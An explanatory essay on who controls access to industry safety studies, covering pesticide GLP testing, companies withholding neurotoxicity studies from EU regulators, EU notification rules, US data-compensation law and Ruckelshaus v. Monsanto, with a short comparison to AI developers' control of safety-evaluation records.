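# Who controls access to industry safety studies, from pesticides and chemicals to AI

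## How a safety study is made, and where its owner can control access

A safety study is an experiment or analysis done to find out whether a product can cause harm. Before a company can sell a pesticide in the United States or the European Union, it must give the regulator a large set of these studies, and the regulator bases its decision mostly on their results. The company normally picks the laboratory, pays for the work and owns the rights in the results, which makes it the data owner. Industrial chemicals follow a similar but looser pattern. A toxicologist, journalist or farm worker who wants to see a study therefore has to get it from the company, or from a regulator that got it from the company. The rules on when either must release it differ considerably from place to place. The same question of access has come up for artificial intelligence (AI), where developers run most of the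 safety tests on their own models and keep most of the records.

### Why the applicant does the testing

The law puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A pesticide generally stays off the market until the applicant has given the regulator enough evidence to approve it, so the regulator can wait for evidence instead of gathering it. In the United States, applicants generate the studies that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires, with some additions from the open literature, according to *Data Requirements for Pesticide Registration*, a guide from the National Pesticide Information Center (NPIC).

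The other reason is money. The German chemical company BASF says in its *FAQ* on data transparency that each chemical requires more than 200 safety studies. An older, undated EPA estimate put the average cost of the full test package for a pesticide used on food or feed crops at about $9.9 million. Even a single study can be expensive. EPA's *Cost Estimates of Studies Required for Pesticide Registration* (2026) lists $349,300 for a study that only checks whether a treatment against pests of people and pets works. At $9.9 million each, testing a hundred new crop pesticides would cost about a billion dollars, far more than governments give pesticide regulators for laboratory work.

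A government could commission a safety study itself and bill the company for it. The cost of the study is therefore a reason for the company to pay, but not a reason for it to choose the laboratory, comment on the draft or own the result.

### One rat study, from protocol to decision

When a company develops a new weedkiller for wheat, regulators want to know what happens to rats that eat a little of it every day for most of their lives.

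The study starts with a protocol, the written plan. EPA's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989) require the protocol to state the strain and number of rats, each dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the measurements, the statistical method and the date on which the sponsor, here the company, approved it. The company has therefore agreed to every dose and measurement before dosing begins. The study director, a scientist at the laboratory, signs the protocol and takes responsibility for everything that follows. The international version of these rules, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 1998), a group of mostly rich countries, requires the sponsor's approval only where national law does.

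The laboratory may belong to the company or to a contractor. Technicians mix the weedkiller into the feed, weigh the animals and note which ones fall ill or die. At the end, a pathologist examines slices of the animals' organs under a microscope. Staff write each entry in ink, then date and initial it. If they correct an entry, they must leave the original readable. These original records and measurements are the raw data.

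The study director uses them to write the study report, a full account of the study that includes the protocol, methods, results and usually tables for individual animals. The sponsoring company sees the report before it is final. OECD's *Position Paper Regarding Possible Influence of Sponsors on Conclusions of GLP Studies* (2020) lists sponsor review of the draft as a common situation, and recommends that laboratories keep the drafts and letters so that inspectors can see what the sponsor commented on. The sponsor may also do the pathology peer review, a second reading of the tissue slides, with the justification that its own staff know the compound best.

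In Europe, the company then writes a study summary, a short account for its application. The authority of one member state puts summaries into its own assessment, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publishes and reviews. In the United States, the company sends EPA the whole study report. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* prescribes the page order, with a statement about confidentiality on page 2, one about laboratory standards on page 3 and, for certain toxicology studies, one on page 4 flagging any results that cross set triggers for possible harm. EPA gives the study a number and files it in its archive.

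Reviewers look, among other things, for the highest dose at which the rats showed no adverse effect. In BASF's example, that dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram per day, and regulators want the most exposed person to take in no more than a hundredth of that, or 0.1. The agency considers this result alongside the other studies, makes its decision, and writes restrictions into the label.

| Document | Who writes it | Who holds it |
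|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Study director, with the company's approval | Laboratory and company |
| Raw data and tissue slides | Laboratory staff | The laboratory's archive or a commercial one; US inspectors may examine them and copy the records |
| Study report | Study director, after the company's comments | Laboratory and company; the regulator, once the company submits it |
| Study summary | Company or regulator | Company and regulator; often the public |
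| Review and decision | Regulator | Regulator; often the public |

Going down the table, the documents generally get shorter and the readers more numerous. Very few people ever see the slides.

### What Good Laboratory Practice guarantees

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is the body of rules on how laboratories plan, run, record and archive these studies. The rules were a response to fraud at Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest private laboratories in the country when US investigators looked into it in the 1970s. According to *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008), EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and the affair put in doubt 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States. Three men from the laboratory went to prison for doctoring data. GLP requires each laboratory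 to have a quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, which inspects the work and checks the final report against the raw data. Government inspectors may also visit and copy records, and EPA won't rely on data from a laboratory that turns them away. A false statement of compliance can lead to prosecution or the loss of a company's registration. These rules are valuable because they let an inspector check a reported result, such as eleven rats with liver tumours, against the records in the archive.

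Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) does not guarantee a good study design. Myers and colleagues wrote about bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that can act like the hormone oestrogen. US and European food regulators had given more weight to two industry-funded GLP studies than to hundreds of academic ones. One of the GLP studies that Myers and colleagues criticised used a strain of rat that reacts to a potent synthetic oestrogen only at 50 micrograms per kilogram per day or more, over a hundred times the dose in a contraceptive pill. A study using such rats may well miss a weaker hormonal effect, however well it is documented. A published reply, *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies*, countered that GLP does require verification of a valid study design, as well as imposing inspections and penalties that academic laboratories mostly don't face.

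The text of the US rule supports Myers and colleagues on study design. The protocol has to describe the design and justify the choice of animal, but nobody outside the company and the laboratory has to agree that the choice was good. Separate test guidelines fill part of this gap by standardising common study types. The reply is stronger on record-keeping, where an ordinary university study has nothing comparable.

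GLP also does not guarantee a fair interpretation. The OECD position paper concludes that the GLP principles and guidance do not sufficiently cover the influence a sponsor may have on a study's outcome. Officials from the national authorities that run the system, including some from EPA, drafted that paper. GLP also does not address whether the company must hand over every study it commissions, which is covered by other laws.

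In 1981, OECD countries agreed to accept each other's test data if the laboratory followed GLP and the OECD's test guidelines. The weedkiller company can therefore send one rat study to regulators in the US, Japan and the EU, which saves money and uses fewer rats. Several governments can then hold the same study report under different laws on who may read it.

### Five points at which the owner can control access

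The company's power over who reads the study comes down to five things: submission, confidentiality claims, timing, form and conditions of use.

A company first controls access by deciding whether to submit a study, because a regulator can't release one it never received. If the company stops a study partway or asks the laboratory to finish it outside GLP, the OECD expects the laboratory to keep the company's explanation and mark the change in its master schedule, a list of all its studies that inspectors can read but the public can't. If a study has helped to win a US approval, the archive must keep the raw data for as long as the company holds the approval, and for at least five years after submission. If the company never submits the study, the minimum is two years. US law limits a company's freedom to withhold studies by requiring it to report evidence of certain adverse effects.

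When the company does submit a study, it can claim that parts of it are confidential business information, meaning information whose release would harm the company commercially. The regulator decides whether the claim is valid, and readers get a sanitised copy, with the confidential parts removed. How much the company can claim depends on the law. For safety studies on registered pesticides, under the EPA manual, companies can claim confidentiality for little more than manufacturing and quality control processes and the inert ingredients, which do not act on the pest.

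A company may delay a study's report at the draft stage. The OECD advises laboratories to write a deadline into the contract, after which the study director issues the report with or without the company's comments. Once the report is issued, the owner may decide when outsiders can read it. BASF offers members of the public full study reports on request, but only if no EU review of the active substance is pending. This keeps readers from seeing the reports while an objection could still change the decision. Lutter, Barrow and colleagues (2012), in *Data Disclosure for Chemical Evaluations*, wanted the data behind EPA decisions to be public by the time the comment period opens.

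I use "form" to mean how much of the study a reader gets and how it is presented. A reader can learn what the company or the regulator concluded from a study summary, but needs each animal's age, sex and test results to redo the statistics. Lutter and colleagues asked EPA to release data at that level of detail.

The last point of control is what a reader may do with the study after obtaining it. BASF's licence covers one copy for personal use and lets scientists quote from the document in a study. BASF can revoke the licence at any time without giving a reason. Governments also set conditions. Before obtaining pesticide data from EPA, a person must affirm that they won't pass it to multinational companies that might use it to register the product abroad.

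### Veto, shaping and the two audiences

These powers differ in strength. An owner veto is the power to stop a regulator, an evaluator or a member of the public from seeing or publishing a study. Owner shaping is the power to set the timing, extent, form or conditions of access without refusing it outright. As a rough test, the owner has a veto if a reader who accepts every condition and is willing to wait still gets nothing. BASF has a veto over access by employees of rival pesticide companies, because it refuses them, but it only shapes access for most other people.

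The line between shaping access and vetoing it blurs. A report that arrives after a decision is of little use to someone who wanted to contest that decision. BASF shapes access when it grants a licence, but it can also veto access at any time because it can revoke the licence without a reason.

The regulator and the public can have very different access to the same study. Lutter and colleagues wrote in 2012 that EPA could get the raw data behind a company's GLP study, since it may disregard any study that breaks the GLP rules. A member of the public who wanted an undisclosed study had to file a freedom of information request for each one and wait for EPA to remove the confidential parts. They also noted that when EPA asks academic researchers for their data, it may get all of it, some or none. EPA may therefore have better access to a company's data than to a university's, while the public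 has poor access to both. Their proposal for wider release grew out of a meeting sponsored by CropLife America, the pesticide makers' association, so support for openness isn't confined to the industry's critics.

Secrecy stops people from reading a study, while a data protection period restricts only how competitors use it. For a number of years, competitors either can't rely on the study to win approval or must pay to do so.

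### What an AI safety evaluation is, and who holds its records

In AI, a safety evaluation tests a model, or its developer's safeguards, for dangerous abilities or behaviour. To test whether a model can break into computer networks, for example, evaluators build an imitation network, give the model a goal and some software tools, and let it work. They repeat this many times and count how often the model succeeds. A program, a person or another AI model scores the attempts. The evaluators may repeat the test with the safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it.

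The records correspond fairly well to those of the rat study. The tasks and scoring rules serve as the protocol, and the raw data are the transcripts, which are complete logs of what the model received, wrote and did. An internal write-up serves as the study report. The public usually gets a system card, in which the developer describes the model and reports its safety evaluations. For most tests, the card is closer to a study summary than to a study report.

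The developer normally holds nearly all of this because it controls the computers the model runs on. A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims, has its own tasks and any transcripts its agreement with the developer lets it keep.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. A toxicologist with enough money can, at least in principle, buy the weedkiller and repeat the study on rats, but nobody can repeat a test on an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access to it. Some AI records are also dangerous to publish in a way that liver data from rats are not, because a transcript of a successful attack can serve as instructions for another.

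## Which studies reach the regulator

Since the early 1990s, European law has required pesticide companies applying for a substance's approval to report the safety studies they have done on it. For most of that time, European authorities had no list of existing studies, so reviewers had little chance of noticing a missing one. Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, two researchers in Stockholm, found a way to look for missing studies by using the US Environmental Protection Agency's files as a list of those that existed.

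*What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) describes a rat study of glyphosate-trimesium, a salt of the weedkiller glyphosate, that the Swiss company Syngenta sponsored in 2001. The offspring of the dosed rats showed changes in how much they moved. Syngenta later joined a group of companies applying to renew glyphosate's approval in the EU, and the group's application left the study out. This case led Mie and Rudén to investigate how often applications left studies out.

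### Thirty-five studies that EPA had received

They chose one type of study, the developmental neurotoxicity test, which looks for damage to the growing brain. Technicians dose female rats every day through pregnancy and nursing, then test the pups' movement, startle reflex, learning and memory, and measure the layers of their brains. The EU asks for this test only when other results give a reason for it, while EPA has required it for some pesticides where the EU didn't. A company could therefore have a study that no European official had asked for.

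Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, gathered the full-scale developmental neurotoxicity studies that EPA had received. They excluded pilot studies, academic work and studies of substances without an EU application they could read, which left 35 studies. They checked for each study in the most recent EU application. If it wasn't there, they searched assessment reports, public comments and minutes of expert meetings to find out when the authorities had learned of it.

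The applications included 26 of the 35 studies. Mie and Rudén found no justification for leaving out any of the other nine (26%).

| Substance | Sponsor, year of study report | How EU authorities learned that the study was missing | Regulatory effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Syngenta, 2005 and 2007 | Austria asked for it, 2016–2018 | Lower safety limits |
| Buprofezin | Unknown, about 2002 | Mie and Rudén told them, 2022 | Unknown |
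| Ethoprophos | Bayer, 2004 | EFSA noticed, 2017 | Contributed to the end of approval |
| Fenamidone | Bayer, 2005 | Mie and Rudén told them, 2022 | Potential |
| Fenamiphos | Bayer, 2004 | Mie and Rudén told them, 2018 | None |
| Fluazinam | Ishihara Sangyo Kaisha, 2005 | In the assessors' draft by 2021 | Potential |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | Syngenta, 2001 | Mie and Rudén told them, 2022 | Potential |
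| Pymetrozine | Syngenta, 2003 | Germany learned of it, about 2017 | Contributed to a hazard classification |
| Pyridaben | Nissan Chemical, 2007 | Mie and Rudén told them, 2022 | Potential |

In five of the nine cases, on this account, EFSA heard about the study from two academics.

Of the nine missing studies, three changed a regulatory decision and four might have. Mie and Rudén counted a study as having a potential effect if it could plausibly lower a safety limit, or if pups suffered at doses that did not obviously harm their mothers. They set the bar low on purpose, because EU law calls for information on potentially harmful effects. In the glyphosate-trimesium study, EPA put the highest harmless dose for the pups at 10 milligrams per kilogram per day, while the EU based its limit for a single day's intake of glyphosate on a dose of 150. However, the risk committee of the European Chemicals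 Agency (ECHA) set the study aside, partly because nobody sells that salt any more.

Press reports gave the delay as 14 to 21 years, including the Guardian extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds*. By the dates in the table, that range fits seven of the nine substances. Austria asked for the abamectin studies sooner than that. The ethoprophos case is more unusual because EU reviewers had evaluated the study in 2005, but it was missing from the 2016 renewal application.

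The 26% figure doesn't necessarily apply to safety studies in general. Companies can probably leave out a test more easily when the EU doesn't routinely require it, so the rate for standard tests may be lower. On the other hand, the method can't detect studies that a company withheld from both EPA and the EU.

### Abamectin, from rat study to lower limit

Abamectin kills insects and mites on crops. Syngenta's laboratory tested it on pregnant rats in 2005, then repeated the study in 2007 because the brain measurements in the first were unreliable. The doses were 0.12, 0.2 and 0.4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Even the highest dose did not harm the mothers, but their pups were underweight and the female pups reached sexual maturity late. EU assessors concluded that even the lowest dose was harmful.

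EU authorities did not have these studies when they decided to approve abamectin in 2008, or when they considered a change to its conditions in 2013. In 2016 a group of five companies, which did not include Syngenta, applied to renew the approval without mentioning the studies. Austria, which was leading the assessment, requested them from Syngenta sometime between 2016 and 2018. By then an international panel of pesticide experts had already used them to set its own long-term limit.

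In 2022 EFSA lowered two limits, the amount a person may take in every day for life and the amount a person may take in on one day, using 0.12 milligrams as the starting point for both. Some existing uses, such as on apples, could now push people over the one-day limit, so the EU restricted or ended them when it renewed the approval in March 2023. In April 2023 Sweden withdrew its authorisation of Vertimec, an abamectin product it had allowed since 2005. When Mie and Rudén asked the Swedish Chemicals Agency, they learned that Syngenta, which held the authorisation, had never told the agency about the studies.

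### Whether the companies had to hand them over

In its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies*, Bayer replied that it had always complied with the law. It argued that the EU did not require the studies and that the other data it had submitted already covered effects on the developing brain. Bayer applied for approval of ethoprophos and fenamiphos in 2002, and it said the studies that US regulators wanted were not ready until later. According to Bayer, no rule covered results that arrived between an application and a decision. It therefore applied the test for products already on the market, which requires a company to report new information only if that information suggests the product no longer meets the conditions for approval.

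The timing argument is reasonable for the 2002 applications. Bayer sold both substances to AMVAC in 2010 and says it passed on all the studies. AMVAC filed the 2016 applications in which Mie and Rudén found the gaps. For ethoprophos, AMVAC included the seven other studies of reproduction and development from the first approval but left out the developmental neurotoxicity study. For fenamiphos, it asked EFSA to waive any requirement for such a study, although one had existed since 2004.

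Timing does not explain why Bayer did not submit the fenamidone study, which dated from 2005, at least eight years before Bayer itself filed the renewal application. Bayer says EFSA agreed that the study was not required. It also says it told the EU authorities that the study existed.

The central disagreement is whether companies must report studies they weren't required to run. Three successive versions of the EU rules, as Mie and Rudén quote them, require a "full and unbiased report of the studies conducted". A company may omit information that isn't necessary, but it must justify the omission. So a company can decline to run a developmental neurotoxicity test that nobody asked for, but once it has run the test, it must report the result or explain why it left it out. The wording supports Mie and Rudén on this point.

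Bayer also claimed that the studies added nothing, which would leave a study's owner to decide what matters. The ethoprophos case is a good reason to doubt that arrangement. In January 2005, a review commissioned by EPA found that young male rats were unusually active at every dose tested. Three months later, an EU evaluation of the same study reported no behavioural effects. EFSA eventually adopted the American reading, which contributed to the EU's decision in 2019 not to renew the approval. Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's conclusion with a regulator's for six of the nine studies, and in four the regulator put the highest harmless dose lower than the laboratory had. Six is a small sample, but these results don't suggest that regulators can let the sponsor decide what is relevant.

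The European Commission sided with the researchers and considers that Bayer and Syngenta breached their legal obligations, according to Chemistry World's *Finding the line between commercially sensitive information and public and environmental protection*. Germany's risk assessment institute, the BfR, said in *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products* that, from a scientific standpoint, companies should submit all available studies. In July 2023, executives from both companies appeared at a European Parliament hearing titled *How to make sure that pesticide manufacturers disclose results of toxicity studies*.

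The practical consequences have been modest. When the research came out, the EU had applied new safety limits in some cases and was still evaluating others, according to the extracts at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In *EU citizens are not protected against neurotoxic effects of pesticides*, the campaign group PAN Europe asked the EU's health commissioner to suspend the five substances still on the market and fine the companies. No fine appears to have followed. Mie and Rudén knew of no EU country that had prosecuted a company for withholding a pesticide study. They compared this with the case of the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2012 accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million for withholding safety data on a diabetes drug from US regulators.

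### Notifying a study before anyone knows the result

Since March 2021, Article 32b of the EU's General Food Law (Regulation 178/2002) has required a company to notify EFSA of any study it commissions to support an application, before the result is known. The company gives the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned completion dates. A laboratory in the EU must separately notify EFSA of the same study and name the company that ordered it. Because both must do this at the outset, neither can wait for the results before choosing which studies to declare. If only one of them files, EFSA can also see that the other did not.

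EFSA then compares the notifications with the application, and there are three ways for the company to get into trouble.

- If the application relies on a study that nobody notified, and the company has no valid justification, the application is invalid. The company can notify the study and apply again, but the authorities won't start checking the new application until six months after the notification.
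- If the company notified a study and left it out without a valid justification, the application is also invalid. The company must submit the study and wait six months from that date before the authorities take up its new application.
- If EFSA discovers the omission only during its scientific review, it stops the clock on the review. The clock restarts six months after the company hands over all the data.

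The sanction is therefore delay, which costs a company money when it has a new product waiting to be sold. A mismatch between two lists is enough to trigger it, without a prosecutor or proof of intent.

Notification does not cover studies that began before March 2021, and most of the evidence on pesticides is older than that. Mie and Rudén counted 318 approved substances in the EU, excluding microorganisms and some low-risk categories, and only four of them had first been approved in the previous five years. Companies that renew an old approval mostly reuse old studies, so the incomplete evidence that Mie and Rudén found will stay in use for many years.

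They don't discuss another gap. The duty to notify EFSA covers studies commissioned to support an application in the EU, but Bayer says that US authorities required or requested the studies on all three of its substances. A company that ordered such a study today purely for EPA could argue that it didn't have to notify EFSA. It would still have to report the study in any later EU application, but EFSA would have no notification to check against, as before 2021.

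Officials also need access to the notifications to use them. National regulators still had questions about access to settle five years after the duty to notify began, since in May 2026 member states added access to the notification database to the agenda of EFSA's *35th Pesticide Steering Network meeting* (2026).

### The same duty for other chemicals from 2027

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* extends notification beyond food and pesticides. From 2 November 2027, companies must notify ECHA of studies they commission under many EU chemicals laws, whether to support an application or dossier or as part of a risk or safety assessment. Studies that already go to EFSA's database are exempt, so companies don't have to file twice.

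The company must identify the chemical, the study's title and scope, the laboratory and the planned dates, and say whether ECHA ordered the study. The laboratory files nearly the same details, plus the company's name. Neither has to send the protocol or the results. An official could learn from an entry that a cancer study on a solvent was planned for 2028, but not which doses were used or whether tumours appeared.

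The European Commission, the EU agencies, and national regulators and enforcement authorities can see the entries, but the public cannot until the company submits the corresponding dossier. ECHA then publishes the notification, minus anything that is confidential in the dossier. The regulation's preamble explains this mainly as consistency with EFSA's database, where the same rule applies. There is also a commercial reason, since a public list of planned studies would show competitors what a company hopes to sell next. The drawback is that if a company gets a bad result and drops the product, no dossier arrives and the entry stays secret, so scientists outside government who work on similar chemicals won't know that the study took place.

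The new regulation is weaker than the food law on enforcement. Lawmakers considered and rejected the measures in Article 32b, which include invalid applications and six-month delays, because the chemicals laws follow very different procedures and lawmakers didn't want a regulation about data to add new barriers to the market. Each member state sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and must report them to the Commission by the day the duty to notify studies starts. The fine for failing to notify a study may therefore be serious in one country and trivial in another.

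Both regimes have trouble with laboratories abroad. A laboratory outside the EU has to notify a study only if an agreement between the EU and its country requires it. Mie and Rudén could identify the laboratory for eight of the nine missing studies. Three were done in Kansas and five in England, which is now also outside the EU. Without such agreements, the laboratories would not have to notify any of these eight studies, and the authorities would depend on the company's own notification.

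### The American duty to report bad news

US law applies later, once a study has a result. Section 6(a)(2) of the federal pesticide law, known as FIFRA, requires a company with a registered pesticide to send EPA any further factual information it has about unreasonable adverse effects. Under EPA's rules, a toxicology study generally counts if it shows harm in a new organ, at a lower dose, after a shorter exposure or more often than earlier studies did. The company usually has 30 days to report it. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers anyone who makes, processes or distributes an industrial chemical. They must tell EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk, unless they know that EPA already has the information.

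These duties reach some studies that European notification misses. They apply regardless of why the company ran the study, which country the laboratory was in, or when the work began. EU pesticide law also requires companies to report adverse findings after approval, but its current wording is narrower than the old one. Until 2011, companies had to report all new information on potentially dangerous effects. They now have to report information suggesting that the product no longer meets the approval criteria, which leaves more to the company's judgement.

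The American duties have the same weakness to some extent, because the company first decides whether a result is bad enough to report. If it decides wrongly or dishonestly, EPA has no list of studies that would show one is missing. In 2005 the chemical company DuPont agreed to pay a civil penalty of $10.25 million to settle EPA's allegations about PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon. One allegation was that DuPont had failed to report evidence from 1981 that PFOA passed from a pregnant worker to her unborn child. EPA had learned of that evidence about twenty years later, from a lawyer representing people who lived near a DuPont plant.

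A duty to report only harmful results also leaves out studies that look clean or ambiguous, but these can still matter. When ECHA's risk committee assessed the insecticide pymetrozine, it found a series of minor effects on development across three studies, including one of the nine that had been missing. The committee thought that no single effect would probably have justified a hazard classification, but that together they did.

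### What each remedy can find

Two further remedies use records that already exist. Regulators can compare their files with those of other countries, as Mie and Rudén did. BfR says it generally does this when it assesses a pesticide, and Rudén told AFP (2023) that it was "low-hanging fruit". Inspectors can also check GLP laboratories' lists of studies against what companies have submitted. Mie and Rudén propose that the Commission start with a few countries or laboratories to see how large the problem is.

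| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notification to EFSA or ECHA | A notified study that the company leaves out of its dossier; a study that only one of the two parties notified | Studies from before the duty began; studies that neither party notified; studies ordered only for a regulator outside the EU |
| US adverse-effect reporting | Harmful results that the company recognises and reports | Results that the company plays down or hides; studies that found no reportable harm |
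| Comparing files between regulators | Old or new studies that went to one regulator and not another | Studies that the company sent to nobody |
| Checking laboratories' GLP lists | Old studies, including those stopped early, even if no regulator ever received them | Work done outside GLP; laboratories whose inspectors don't share their lists |

Checking laboratories' lists looks like the most useful addition for existing pesticides, because it is the only remedy here that could uncover an old study no regulator has ever received, even if the company doesn't disclose it. It would take a lot of tedious work by inspectors in several countries, and finding most of the nine missing studies would have required help from the British or American authorities.

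Rudén told AFP that the most important step would be to take responsibility for testing away from the producers. She and Mie propose that a public authority order each study from a commercial laboratory and bill the company. The authority would then know about each of these studies from the start, so the company couldn't withhold one. The company could still run its own tests before approaching the authority, and drop a chemical without telling anyone what it had found.

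## Why competitors can be stopped from using a study that anyone may read

Companies' best commercial argument for keeping safety studies secret is that a rival could free-ride, using the studies to win approval without paying for any tests. Suppose one company spends millions of dollars testing a weedkiller, and another learns to make the same chemical. If the second company can send the regulator copies of the first company's studies, it can sell the weedkiller for less because it has no testing costs to recover. Companies that expect this have less reason to develop and test new chemicals.

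The chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about what the EPA could do with those data. Developing a pesticide could take 14 to 22 years. Monsanto brought only about one in 10,000 of the chemicals it tested to market, and the average company about one in 20,000, so each successful product had to cover the cost of many failures.

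Patents solve only part of the problem. *FIFRA and the “Taking” of Trade Secrets* (Gannon, 1980) pointed out that a company can patent a new chemical but not the results of testing it, so data producers have relied on trade secrecy instead. The patent on the chemical may also lose several years of its term before regulators approve the product.

A free-riding competitor does harm when it relies on the study to get approval. A regulator can prevent this by refusing to count the study in the competitor's favour, while still letting everyone read it.

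### Separate rules for reading and relying

The US Congress took this approach in 1978, when it amended the federal pesticide law, FIFRA. It opened the results of safety tests on registered pesticides to the public, with a few exceptions. Separate rules, now in section 3(c)(1)(F), govern the use of those results to register a product. They work because a competitor needs EPA's approval, a condition that most AI developers don't face.

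A company that registers a product containing a new active ingredient gets exclusive use of the studies it submitted for that purpose for ten years from the date of registration. During that period, EPA may not use the studies to support anyone else's application unless the owner agrees in writing. According to EPA's registration manual, the company can earn one extra year for every three minor uses it adds, such as treatments for crops that few farmers grow, up to a maximum of three extra years.

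After that, a rival may cite a study without permission, but only if it has offered to pay the owner. This right to compensation ends 15 years after the owner submitted the study, and anyone may then cite it without paying. The right also covers studies that never had exclusive use, including those that EPA requires once a product is on the market.

*Satisfaction of Data Requirements and Protection of Data Submitters' Rights* (1984), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a company no data submitter's rights for submitting a study from the public literature. On a plain reading, a company could lose its right to payment if it publishes its study in a journal before submitting it, but keeps that right if EPA releases the study. This may give companies a reason to avoid publishing in journals.

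A rival can also repeat the tests itself, even during the period of exclusive use. EPA's original rules, issued in 1979, made this harder because most applicants had to cite every relevant study in EPA's files. A rival with a full set of its own studies could still need the first company's permission to cite the exclusive ones. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc objected, and a federal court ruled in January 1983 that EPA couldn't require applicants to cite every relevant study. EPA's *Pesticide Programs; Pesticide Registration and Classification Procedures* (1984) let applicants cite either all the relevant studies or one for each requirement.

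### A $2 million study and a late rival

In a hypothetical case, a two-year rat study cost $2 million. The owner submitted it in March 2020 and EPA registered the weedkiller in March 2022, so exclusive use ends in March 2032 and the right to compensation ends in March 2035. No patent stands in the way of a rival company. The rival is purely American, which matters because EPA may not give the study to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. The rival has been able to ask EPA for the study since 2022.

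| Year the rival applies | May it rely on the study? | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Only with the owner's written permission | Whatever the owner asks, or about $2 million to repeat the study |
| 2033 | Yes, once it has offered to pay | A negotiated sum: $1 million if the two companies split the cost equally, or $500,000 if the rival pays in proportion to a 25% share of the market |
| 2036 | Yes | Nothing |

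The sums for 2033 are only illustrations, because Congress never said how to calculate the payment. The lawyers Bergeson and Hutton noted in *FIFRA* in 2005 that EPA's rules don't say either, and that no court had settled the question. The rival will want to pay a share of the laboratory's bill, but the owner may argue that the rival should pay for the benefit of entering the market years earlier, which could be worth more than the study cost.

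If the owner wants $1.5 million and the rival offers $500,000, they have 90 days from the offer to agree. After that, either can ask a federal mediation service to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision is final except in cases of fraud or similar misconduct. EPA takes no part in the dispute and doesn't delay the rival's registration while it goes on. An owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment, and a rival that refuses, or ignores the award, can lose its registration. From March 2032, the owner can make the rival pay for using the study but can't use the study to keep the rival out of the market.

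An owner can collect payment for longer by submitting new studies. Suppose EPA demands a study of the weedkiller's effects on bees, and the owner submits it in 2030. Until 2045, a rival that cites the bee study must offer to pay for it, though the owner never gets exclusive use of it. The rival that applies in 2036 could use the rat study for free but would still owe something for the bee study.

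### McGarity and Shapiro's waiting period

In *The Trade Secret Status of Health and Safety Testing Information* (Harvard Law Review, 1980), the American law professors McGarity and Shapiro thought the government could protect testing more simply. They proposed that Congress make all safety testing data public and give the company that produced them a fixed lead time, during which agencies would not rely on the data to approve a competitor's product.

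At the time, agencies and courts generally took their definition of a trade secret from private law, where it covered almost any information that gave a business an advantage over its competitors. Safety tests easily fit that definition. McGarity and Shapiro argued that the definition had grown out of very different concerns and was a poor guide to what the public should be able to learn from a government agency. Where Congress hadn't decided the matter, they wanted agencies to weigh the public's need for the data against the need to protect incentives for innovation.

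According to *Trade Secrets and Disclosure*, the Cato Institute's summary of the article, they thought disclosure had considerable benefits. Scientists outside the agency could check its work. Consumers could decide for themselves whether a risk that was acceptable on average was acceptable to them. Companies wouldn't need to repeat tests, some of which might endanger human volunteers, and researchers could learn from each other's findings. This last benefit is also a kind of free riding, which FIFRA permits. A rival that reads that one family of chemicals causes liver damage can research other chemicals instead, without owing the study's owner any compensation.

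McGarity and Shapiro took the incentive problem seriously and rejected disclosure with no protection. They found compensation attractive in principle but expected it to be expensive to run, since somebody has to value the data and divide the bill among several imitators. Twenty-five years later, Bergeson and Hutton described the payment standard as unsettled, which suggests that this concern was justified. A fixed lead time avoids those disputes but is cruder, because applying one day later can change whether a rival is shut out or can use the data without paying.

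They also wanted manufacturers to prove how much lead time they needed, because only the manufacturers had the figures. It is sensible to put the burden on them, but they also have a motive to exaggerate their costs, so officials would need to see the accounts.

### What the government had promised Monsanto

Monsanto claimed that the 1978 amendments took its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. In 1983 a federal district court agreed. It found that the law gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense", and it barred EPA from applying the new rules on disclosure and reliance. EPA could no longer let applicants cite other companies' data without permission, and it reported that this ruling and another on its citation rules had together nearly halted registration. The industry was divided, and the Pesticide Producers Association and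 the manufacturer PPG Industries filed briefs supporting EPA when the case reached the US Supreme Court.

The justices agreed with Monsanto that its data could be property. Missouri, where the company had its headquarters, treated trade secrets as property, and both sides accepted that much of the data contained or related to trade secrets. It was harder to decide whether EPA took that property when it published a study or used it to assess a rival's application. The Court based its answer on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the study.

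Monsanto had no claim for studies it submitted from October 1978 onwards. Companies knew from the amended law how long exclusive use would last and that EPA could disclose most safety data at any time. Monsanto submitted its studies anyway in exchange for permission to sell its products.

Monsanto also had no claim over studies submitted before 22 October 1972. Until then, the pesticide law didn't mention disclosure of safety data. A general criminal statute punished officials who revealed trade secrets without authority, but seven justices didn't consider that a promise of confidentiality. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, pointing out that the government had kept such data confidential in practice. She found it hard to imagine that applicants had expected anything else. Her argument about public disclosure is persuasive, since companies could hardly have foreseen a policy the government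 had never followed.

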